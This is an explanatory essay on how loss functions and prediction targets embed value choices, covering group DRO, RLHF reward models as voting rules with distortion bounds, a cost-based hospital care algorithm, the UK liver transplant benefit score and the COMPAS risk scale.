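On Waterbirds, the measured effect of group DRO on average accuracy depends on how the average is weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data and found that group DRO reduced average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Roder and Schweighofer used plain accuracy on the test images, where birds of each kind appear equally often on both backgrounds, and found that group DRO was slightly more accurate than average-loss training, at 94.8% compared with 93.6%. Whether protecting the worst group lowers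 accuracy therefore depends on where people will use the model.

Fazelpour also points out that many models only advise people. If a reviewer misses nearly all of one model's 39 errors but catches 40 of another's 62, the less accurate model leads to better decisions. Models also change the conditions in which they operate. An update that raises overall accuracy can introduce errors in cases where experienced users had learned to trust the old version, so users and model together may perform worse.

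Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that researchers usually speak of the "cost of fairness" and rarely of the "cost of accuracy", which implies that only fairness needs a justification. The complaint is reasonable, but they go too far in arguing that the language of optimisation necessarily sets fairness and accuracy against each other. Designers also discover that one model is better on both measures by plotting models against them.

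Some conflicts remain after all these corrections, and Fazelpour acknowledges that a wider view can reveal new ones. For example, a lender might equalise approval rates by granting loans to people in a disadvantaged group who are unlikely to repay. More people in the group would get credit now, but the defaults would damage their credit records and could widen the gap between the groups later.

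## Language models: how the loss for human preferences settles disagreement

People can disagree about a chatbot's answers without anyone being wrong, whereas each Waterbirds picture has a correct label, either waterbird or landbird. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's judgements needs a rule for combining them, and the usual loss function supplies one, even if the developer doesn't think of it as a rule.

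### From comparisons to a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then commonly tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a number $r(y)$, and tune the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

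The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. If the annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$$

This loss is the cross-entropy. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and 1.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 lower.

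The last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the tuned model's probability of producing each answer, $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The optimal $\pi$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. A weak penalty (small $\lambda$) can turn a small difference in reward into near certainty. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.3, the higher-reward answer becomes 1.35 times as likely with $\lambda=1$, but 20 times as likely with $\lambda=0.1$.

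Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared ranking. That is reasonable for tasks on which people largely agree. But when 60% of annotators choose one answer, all the annotators might lean slightly towards it, or 60% might love it while 40% hate it. The fitted reward is the same in both cases.

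### Why the loss works like a Borda count

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer that candidate to the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in the same order as this rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

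The intuition comes from the point where the loss is lowest. A small change in $r(y)$ no longer helps there, so the slope is zero, which (leaving out any penalty on large rewards) gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The right side adds up the shares of people who prefer $y$ to each other answer, and the left side adds up the reward model's predictions of those shares. Training therefore makes the predicted total match the actual total for every answer, though the prediction for any single pair of answers may be wrong. Since raising an answer's reward raises its predicted total, an answer with a larger total must have a higher reward.

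*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Solving the equations above gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Contest | Actual share | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Red over green** | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |
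| **Red over blue** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 58% |
| **Blue over green** | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |

Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. The reward model is fitted to match these totals, so it gives red the highest reward even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After standard RLHF, the model answered "red" with a probability close to one. When they removed green from the options, the same training produced "blue", even though nobody in this population prefers green to red.

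### Is the compromise a mistake?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want a majority's first choice to win, which here is blue, because three of the five people rank it first. But the other two rank blue last, while everyone ranks red first or second. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice $s$ and a last choice 0, then red is worth $2+3s$ in total and blue is worth 3. Red is therefore better for the group whenever a second choice is worth more than a third of a first choice.

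Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves. Halpern and colleagues also relay the classic complaint that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Broad acceptability seems a respectable standard for a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer. But the comparisons don't reveal $s$, so a developer who trains on them hasn't checked whether red is the better compromise.

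According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition fails when one answer matters much more to a few people than to the rest. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 students each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 50, mentioning it produces an average gain of 9.2 units, even though 80 of the 100 students would prefer an answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

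According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. Though it looks like data cleaning, this step changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each answer wins. Blue beats both other colours, so it now wins.

Annotators can also gain by lying. If the three people who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red's total falls to 4, green's rises to 5 and blue wins with 6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive, with random dictatorship as its main example. Under that rule, the top choice of one randomly drawn person wins, so nobody gains by lying, but an answer that everyone ranks second can never win.

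### How much can comparisons hide?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. For a given population, the ratio is

$$\frac{\max_{\pi^\star}\text{AvgUtil}(\pi^\star)}{\text{AvgUtil}(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that training produces, meaning its probabilities of giving each answer, and $\pi^\star$ ranges over all the policies it could have produced. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

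Gölz and colleagues assume that each user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $u$ is that user's own utility and users choose more reliably when $\beta$ is larger. If users pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

Even unlimited data can be insufficient to identify the best answer if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta=4.6$ and 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority almost always votes for A, while the majority has only a weak preference and votes against it 61% of the time. Every contest between two answers is therefore a tie, and no training method could identify A from these comparisons, even though A gives an average utility of 0.19 and the others give 0.08.

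Gölz and colleagues prove that for any method there are populations with a distortion of essentially

$$B=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

or more, which is 2.34 for $\beta=4.6$. They compare three methods with this limit. RLHF uses a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, whatever permitted policy it is up against.

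| Method | Distortion if the model can drift freely | Distortion if drift is limited |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF and DPO** | Above $B$, at most $B^2$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| **Nash learning** | $B$ | $B$ |

For $\beta=4.6$ and free drift, Nash learning guarantees users at least 43% of the best possible average utility, and RLHF guarantees at least 18%. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that Nash learning does better in a given population. In the colour example, if second choices are worth 0.9, Nash learning picks blue, for an average utility of 0.6, and RLHF picks red, for an average utility of 0.94.

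### The limit on drift and the choice of pairs

Limiting a language model's drift can make a bad ranking matter more. A reward model may rank the best answer correctly and the others wrongly. Those errors do no harm as long as the language model can move to the best answer, but a limit on drift may prevent that.

Suppose 95% of users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while the other 5% get 1 from B and nothing from A or C. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons involve C. With $\beta=4.6$, A beats C 4.8% of the time and B beats C 5.9% of the time, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on drift keeps it from learning to, and RLHF moves it from A towards B, although B's average utility is 0.05 and A's is 0.19. If the developer had asked people to compare A and B directly, 68% would have chosen A. Nash learning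 uses this direct comparison and would move the model towards A.

Here a minority of 5% gets the outcome it prefers and everyone else is worse off, whereas in the Pell Grant example the minority loses. The bounds therefore mean that average utility can be low and that who loses may depend on which answers people happened to compare, not that RLHF always favours majorities.

In the colour example, the answer with the highest reward depends on how often the developer draws green, even if no one's preferences change. If the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently, red gets the highest reward when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue does when green makes up less. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the developer doesn't draw the two answers independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as people compare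 every pair at least some of the time.

Their exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own answers, so ordinary practice may be closer to the matched case than to the mismatched one.

Language models also produce many versions of the same answer, and these act like extra candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives an answer less weight in the loss when many other answers are similar to it. Someone still has to define similarity. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" are close as strings of text but can give opposite advice, so the developer should not treat them as copies.

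### Other ways to combine preferences

Maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning, choose a probability distribution $p$ over answers such that, for every other distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)\big]\ge 0$$

If one answer beats every other answer by a majority, it gets all the probability. The majority therefore prevails, even if its members' preferences are weak. In the colour experiment, a method of this kind trained Gemma to answer "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

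Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, even though the rankings gave no reason to favour it. Random answers seem fair for colours or poems, but they are harder to accept when two people ask whether a drug is safe and could get different answers.

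Methods of this kind also work on ordinary language-model training, beyond the toy problem of colours. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a new variant consistently outperformed existing RLHF and Nash learning methods using the same amount of compute.

A developer who cares most about the worst-off users can sort people into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group and maximise the reward of the group with the lowest, as MaxMin-RLHF does. In the five-person example with $s=0.5$, this method would answer "red" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, which gives both groups an average of 0.67. It would do the same if one group had two members and the other three thousand. As with images, giving the worst-off group priority can leave everyone else much worse off.

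This approach also requires comparing rewards between groups, but the Bradley-Terry loss determines only differences between answers. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves the loss unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to choose a common scale because it can't be inferred from the comparisons. The data may also contain too little information to identify the groups. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into strong supporters and opponents. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions, so a developer who wants an egalitarian objective should plan for it before collecting data.

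Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer, which is wide when people disagree about the answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction an annotator had followed. They then gave the model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

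| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Distribution, ranked by average** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Distribution, ranked by pessimistic estimate** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, which penalises disagreement. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. Penalising disagreement is sensible when people disagree about harm. But the Pell Grant also divides opinion, so the same caution might lead a chatbot to mention it even less. The experiment tested only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots tuned with them.

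Developers could also let a model's answers depend on who is asking. If half of users value only one answer and half only another, any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that varies with the user's group can reach 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that varies with the user's groups, which may overlap. The policy has the same distortion bound $B$ for every group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. This is more demanding than raising only the lowest group's result, because the guarantee also covers groups that are already doing well.

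Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. A chatbot's answer about how to treat an employee or an ex-partner affects people who aren't users, and a policy can please each user without taking those people's interests into account. Halpern and colleagues also note the worry that personalised answers will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

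### Would a better reward model help?

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score every answer independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Unrestricted Bradley-Terry training never produces such a ranking, so the choice of model family can remove a guarantee that the loss function would otherwise provide.

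More detailed features don't remove disagreement, however. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the avoidable part of the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss from predicting every comparison correctly. For each pair of answers, $\bar p$ is the actual share of people who prefer one to the other, $\tilde p$ is the average of that share over all pairs that look the same to the reward model, and $\hat p$ is the model's prediction. The first term measures how much information the features leave out, and the second measures how far any single set of rewards fails to fit what remains.

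Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. To fit these preferences exactly, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is impossible. It minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same reward, which leaves an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison. This excess loss is the same whether or not the model's features distinguish the answers, but it counts entirely as disagreement if they do and entirely as missing information if they don't.

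In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that finer features reduced the first term and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Developers probably shouldn't use coarser features on this evidence, because a perfectly fitted reward model could ignore the extra detail and do no worse on the same comparisons. The rise in the total probably reflects imperfect fitting. The split is more useful as a diagnosis, since a developer whose remaining loss is mostly disagreement won't reduce it by using a bigger reward model.

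### From the theorems to deployed chatbots

The theorems mostly concern a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. A deployed chatbot has to generalise from sparse comparisons to new prompts, and its developer may have used majority labels, a written list of principles or several training methods in turn. We therefore can't conclude that a given chatbot follows Borda's rule, let alone that its distortion is 5. The experiments on colours and coffee confirm the mechanisms but don't measure how strong they are in products people use.

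If written principles replace annotators, people still have to agree on the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue more generally that loss functions act as voting rules, often without anyone explicitly examining the values involved. They list 18 open problems, including how to audit rules that a system has learned from data. A developer could start by publishing who made the comparisons, how it chose the pairs and whether it kept the split votes.

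The theory applies most directly to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous language models and ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with no tuning step in between. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. The ranking can also depend on which models the site pairs, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

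## Hospital care programmes: reading predicted cost as medical need

A chatbot's reward model predicts which answers annotators will pick, and developers use that prediction as a stand-in for what helps users. Other models also rely on stand-ins, because a model's target is seldom exactly what its users care about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial tool that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The tool predicted medical costs, not illness, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

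### How the tool chose patients

Many American health systems run programmes for people with complex health needs, which might give a patient a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to decide whom to consider.

The tool in the study used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who could consider them for the programme.

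Obermeyer and colleagues examined records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They grouped patients with similar scores and counted each person's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Because this count misses undiagnosed conditions, the researchers also compared test results. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

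The researchers simulated a selection without this gap to estimate how many places it affected. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' enrolment decisions corrected only a small part of the gap.

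### Accurate for cost, unequal for illness

The tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* also mentions patients' trust in their doctors, which can affect whether they seek treatment.

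Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs 12,000 dollars a year. The other lives far from a clinic, can't easily take time off work, and costs 8,000. If their circumstances don't change, a model that predicts next year's costs perfectly will score them at 12,000 and 8,000. With a cut-off of 12,000, the hospital enrols only the first patient.

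Now suppose that each condition costs 3,000 dollars a year in group A and 2,000 in group B.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

A patient in group B needs six conditions to reach the cut-off that a patient in group A reaches with four. Write $C$ for cost, $H$ for the number of conditions, $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group. The score is equally calibrated for cost,

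$$E[C\mid S=s,\,G=A]=E[C\mid S=s,\,G=B]=s,$$

where $E$ stands for the average. But for illness,

$$\frac{E[H\mid S=s,\,G=B]}{E[H\mid S=s,\,G=A]}=\frac{3{,}000}{2{,}000}=1.5.$$

A more flexible model family can't close this gap, because the predictions are already perfect. More records from group B wouldn't change the predictions, because those patients do cost less. A different cut-off, even one based on the harm of each kind of error as in the chest X-ray case, would still admit patients from group A with fewer conditions than those from group B. Separate cut-offs of 12,000 for group A and 8,000 for group B would treat people with four conditions alike, but the hospital would then have to use each patient's group in its decision.

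Cost has some advantages as a prediction target. Insurers record it for everybody in the same unit, and care programmes partly aim to prevent expensive hospital stays. An insurer could reasonably use the same score to plan next year's budget. But a hospital makes a mistake if it treats a high predicted cost as proof of medical need, much as a court would if it treated a predicted arrest as a predicted crime.

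### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share of the selected group |
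|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable cost** | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total cost and a larger share of total illness. A team that looked only at how well each model predicted its own target would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

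The 26.7% figure is a better guide than the 46.5% figure to what a new target could achieve. The 46.5% comes from a simulated exchange that used patients' recorded conditions, which a model has to predict, and continued until illness at the cut-off was equal between the groups.

The researchers took their findings to the tool's developer. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with them on a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. At equal scores, Black patients had originally had 48,772 more active conditions in total than White patients. With the new target the excess was 7,758, a fall of 84%. (Chicago Booth gives 86%.)

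The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe cases alike and omits illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, so it may still understate need among people with poor access to care. The combined target was practical because the developer could build it from records it already held.

All the detailed evidence on patients' health concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises that the findings may not apply elsewhere. They don't establish how large the gap is in tools that hospitals used in 2025 or 2026. A hospital could estimate the gap in its own tool by repeating the comparison on its own patients, provided it has a measure of health besides the one in the score.

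### Predicting the benefit of a liver transplant

A hospital might want to give places in a programme to the patients who would benefit most. Neither cost nor illness measures that benefit. A very ill patient, for example, can benefit little from an extra nurse. To estimate benefit, a model has to predict what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme.

The UK has used a score of this kind since 20 March 2018 to offer livers from donors who die after a brain injury. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that these livers previously went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and that each centre chose patients by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, expected the change to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths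 on the waiting list, according to its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Need means choosing whoever will die soonest without a transplant. Utility means choosing whoever will live longest with one. Benefit, which the health service adopted, means choosing whoever gains the most time from the transplant.

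NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor, including both people's ages, that determine the Transplant Benefit Score. For each donated liver, a computer ranks suitable patients by the score, and the transplant service offers them the liver in that order. Super-urgent patients and some others come first, under separate rules. The computer also randomly assigns about a tenth of the remaining livers to patients with less common reasons for needing a transplant, whom it ranks mainly by waiting time. The score does not apply to livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and transplant centres choose who receives them.

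### Survival counted for five years

The policy doesn't state the period over which the score counts survival, but an earlier technical document does. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus estimated five-year survival on the list. In symbols, it is

$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^{5}S_{\text{transplant}}(t)\,dt-\int_0^{5}S_{\text{list}}(t)\,dt,$$

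where $S(t)$ is the probability of still being alive after $t$ years. Each integral is the expected time alive during the next five years. The result, usually given in days, can't exceed 1,826, however many decades a patient might gain.

The table shows three hypothetical patients whose survival is known exactly. The last four columns give the years each would gain if the score counted only the first 5, 10 or 20 years, or all years.

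| Patient | Lives without transplant | Lives with transplant | 5-year limit | 10-year limit | 20-year limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 30** | 3 years | 40 years | 2 | 7 | **17** | **37** |
| **Aged 62** | 1 year | 15 years | 4 | **9** | 14 | 14 |
| **Aged 68** | 6 months | 6 years | **4.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The oldest patient ranks first if the score counts survival only up to five years, the 62-year-old if it counts up to ten, and the youngest if it counts up to twenty or has no limit. All three would live more than five years with a transplant, so the five-year score gives each of them five years minus the time they would survive without one. It therefore ranks them in the same order as a score based on need.

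Real scores behave similarly. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients, so the score mostly measures how long people would survive without one. Among patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, the median predicted survival after a transplant was 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over and 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without a transplant, the figures were 263 and 861 days. The older group's median score was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group, although a standard blood test measure showed no difference in the severity of their liver disease.

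Both this score and the American hospital tool measure something narrower than what their users want to know. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the tool forecast spending. The transplant service wanted to find those who would gain the most life. Its score predicts survival over only five years, so even a perfect prediction would leave out the younger patient's later decades.

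Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015. They also quote the developers' explanation that five-year data "were readily available" while longer follow-up was not. In the terms Sterkenburg borrows from Ward, this was a motivating reason. A designer could offer a different, justifying reason, that everyone has an equal claim to the next five years and older people shouldn't lose out for having fewer years left. Some people would find that persuasive, but it fits poorly with a scheme whose stated aim is to increase life-years, and a lack of data doesn't establish it.

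### Deaths on the list and waits for younger patients

Waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and patients survived longer after joining the list. A larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates on the list became more equal across ages. This shift was at least partly justified, since some of the older recipients might otherwise have died waiting.

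The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

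These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score. The UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time, which could have saved lives by itself, as Narayanan and colleagues note. The pandemic also disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021.

Younger patients have waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, according to NHS figures reported by the BBC and cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, NHS Blood and Transplant says 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. One liver specialist therefore overstated the problem in telling the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Still, about two thirds of the young adults in those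 figures got a liver by a route that doesn't use the score.

Survival figures also leave out how people live while they wait. Someone with severe symptoms but a low risk of dying soon can have a low score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, a patient who received a transplant at 39 describes waiting over three years and becoming too ill to work. The organisations asked for quality of life to be included in the scheme and for life-years beyond the five-year limit to be considered.

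### The 2022 revision and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score, but mainly to correct a problem affecting another group. The original model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, so the cancer patients rarely reached the top of the ranking. In 2021 the agency simulated 14 versions of the score using 1,194 patient registrations from 2018 and 2019. In a simulation of the original version, cancer patients came first for only 5% of livers, although they made up 21% of the list.

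The results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, shows that a judgement about how to share livers between groups of patients helped to determine the score. The version with the most life-years produced an estimated 4,131 patient-years but ranked a cancer patient first for just 3% of livers, which the working group considered too few. The group recommended a version with an estimated 3,886 patient-years, which ranked a cancer patient first for 15%. Estimated deaths and removals from the list were similar, at 51 and 48. The group also had doubts about the older survival curves, so the difference of 245 years isn't a precise measure of the life-years given up for fairer access.

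Those doubts arose because most people on the list receive a transplant, die or leave within about two years, so the records contain little direct evidence about who would survive five years without one. Patients also tend to receive livers when their risk of dying is high, and nobody observes what would have happened to them without the transplant. The original model tried to correct for this by giving more weight to comparable patients who were still waiting. For the recommended version, the group replaced the basic survival curves with estimates from published studies and other registries.

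The recommended version also gave more livers to older people, because cancer patients on the list tend to be older. The table shows the share of registered patients in each age group who received a liver in practice and in the simulation.

| Age | Actual allocation, 2018–19 | Recommended version, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **17–29** | 51% | 39% |
| **30–39** | 39% | 38% |
| **40–49** | 38% | 31% |
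| **50–59** | 45% | 41% |
| **60–69** | 55% | 63% |

The revision does not account for all of the difference, because transplant centres decided which patients actually received the livers, while the simulation followed the score. Even so, improving access for one disadvantaged group probably reduced it for another.

The agency updated the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, but the five-year limit remained. A full review followed in 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its response to the draft report, *NLOS*, endorses the report's main recommendations, including a score for need that takes account of quality of life, an appeals process, and a rule against using age as an unadjusted variable.

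In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that work was under way to examine the effects of the recommendations. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move into implementation.

A score for need would no longer require predicting survival after the transplant, but people could still disagree about age. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same test results, leaving age out would understate their need. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old were equally likely to die while waiting, the score would rank them equally, even though the younger patient might gain several more decades of life.

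## The COMPAS score: what courts take a risk number to mean

The UK's liver score only has to rank patients, because the next organ goes to whoever ranks first. COMPAS, a tool that courts and prisons across the United States use to assess offenders, also ranks people, but a judge must then decide what one person's rank means.

The company Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. The COMPAS general recidivism score predicts whether someone will commit a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

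### From raw score to label

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret, but its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) outlines a linear equation that combines 25 items into a raw score for general recidivism. In a reference sample of 7,381 offenders, the raw scores ran from −2.84 to 1.87.

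Northpointe then sorts the raw scores of a reference population, which it calls a norm group, and divides them into ten groups of roughly equal size, numbered 1 to 10. A new defendant's score is the number of the group that their raw score falls into. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Four hypothetical defendants would score as follows under the guide's cut-points.

| Raw score | Score out of 10 | Label |
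|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | Low |
| −0.3 | 5 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 10 | High |
| 1.8 | 10 | High |

Ranking people discards how far apart they are. The last two defendants are 1.1 points apart but get the same score, while the first two are 0.2 points apart but get different labels. Ranking also discards how often people reoffend. If everyone became half as likely to reoffend but gave the same answers, no score would change. The ranking always labels about 30% of the norm group "high" risk, however dangerous its members are.

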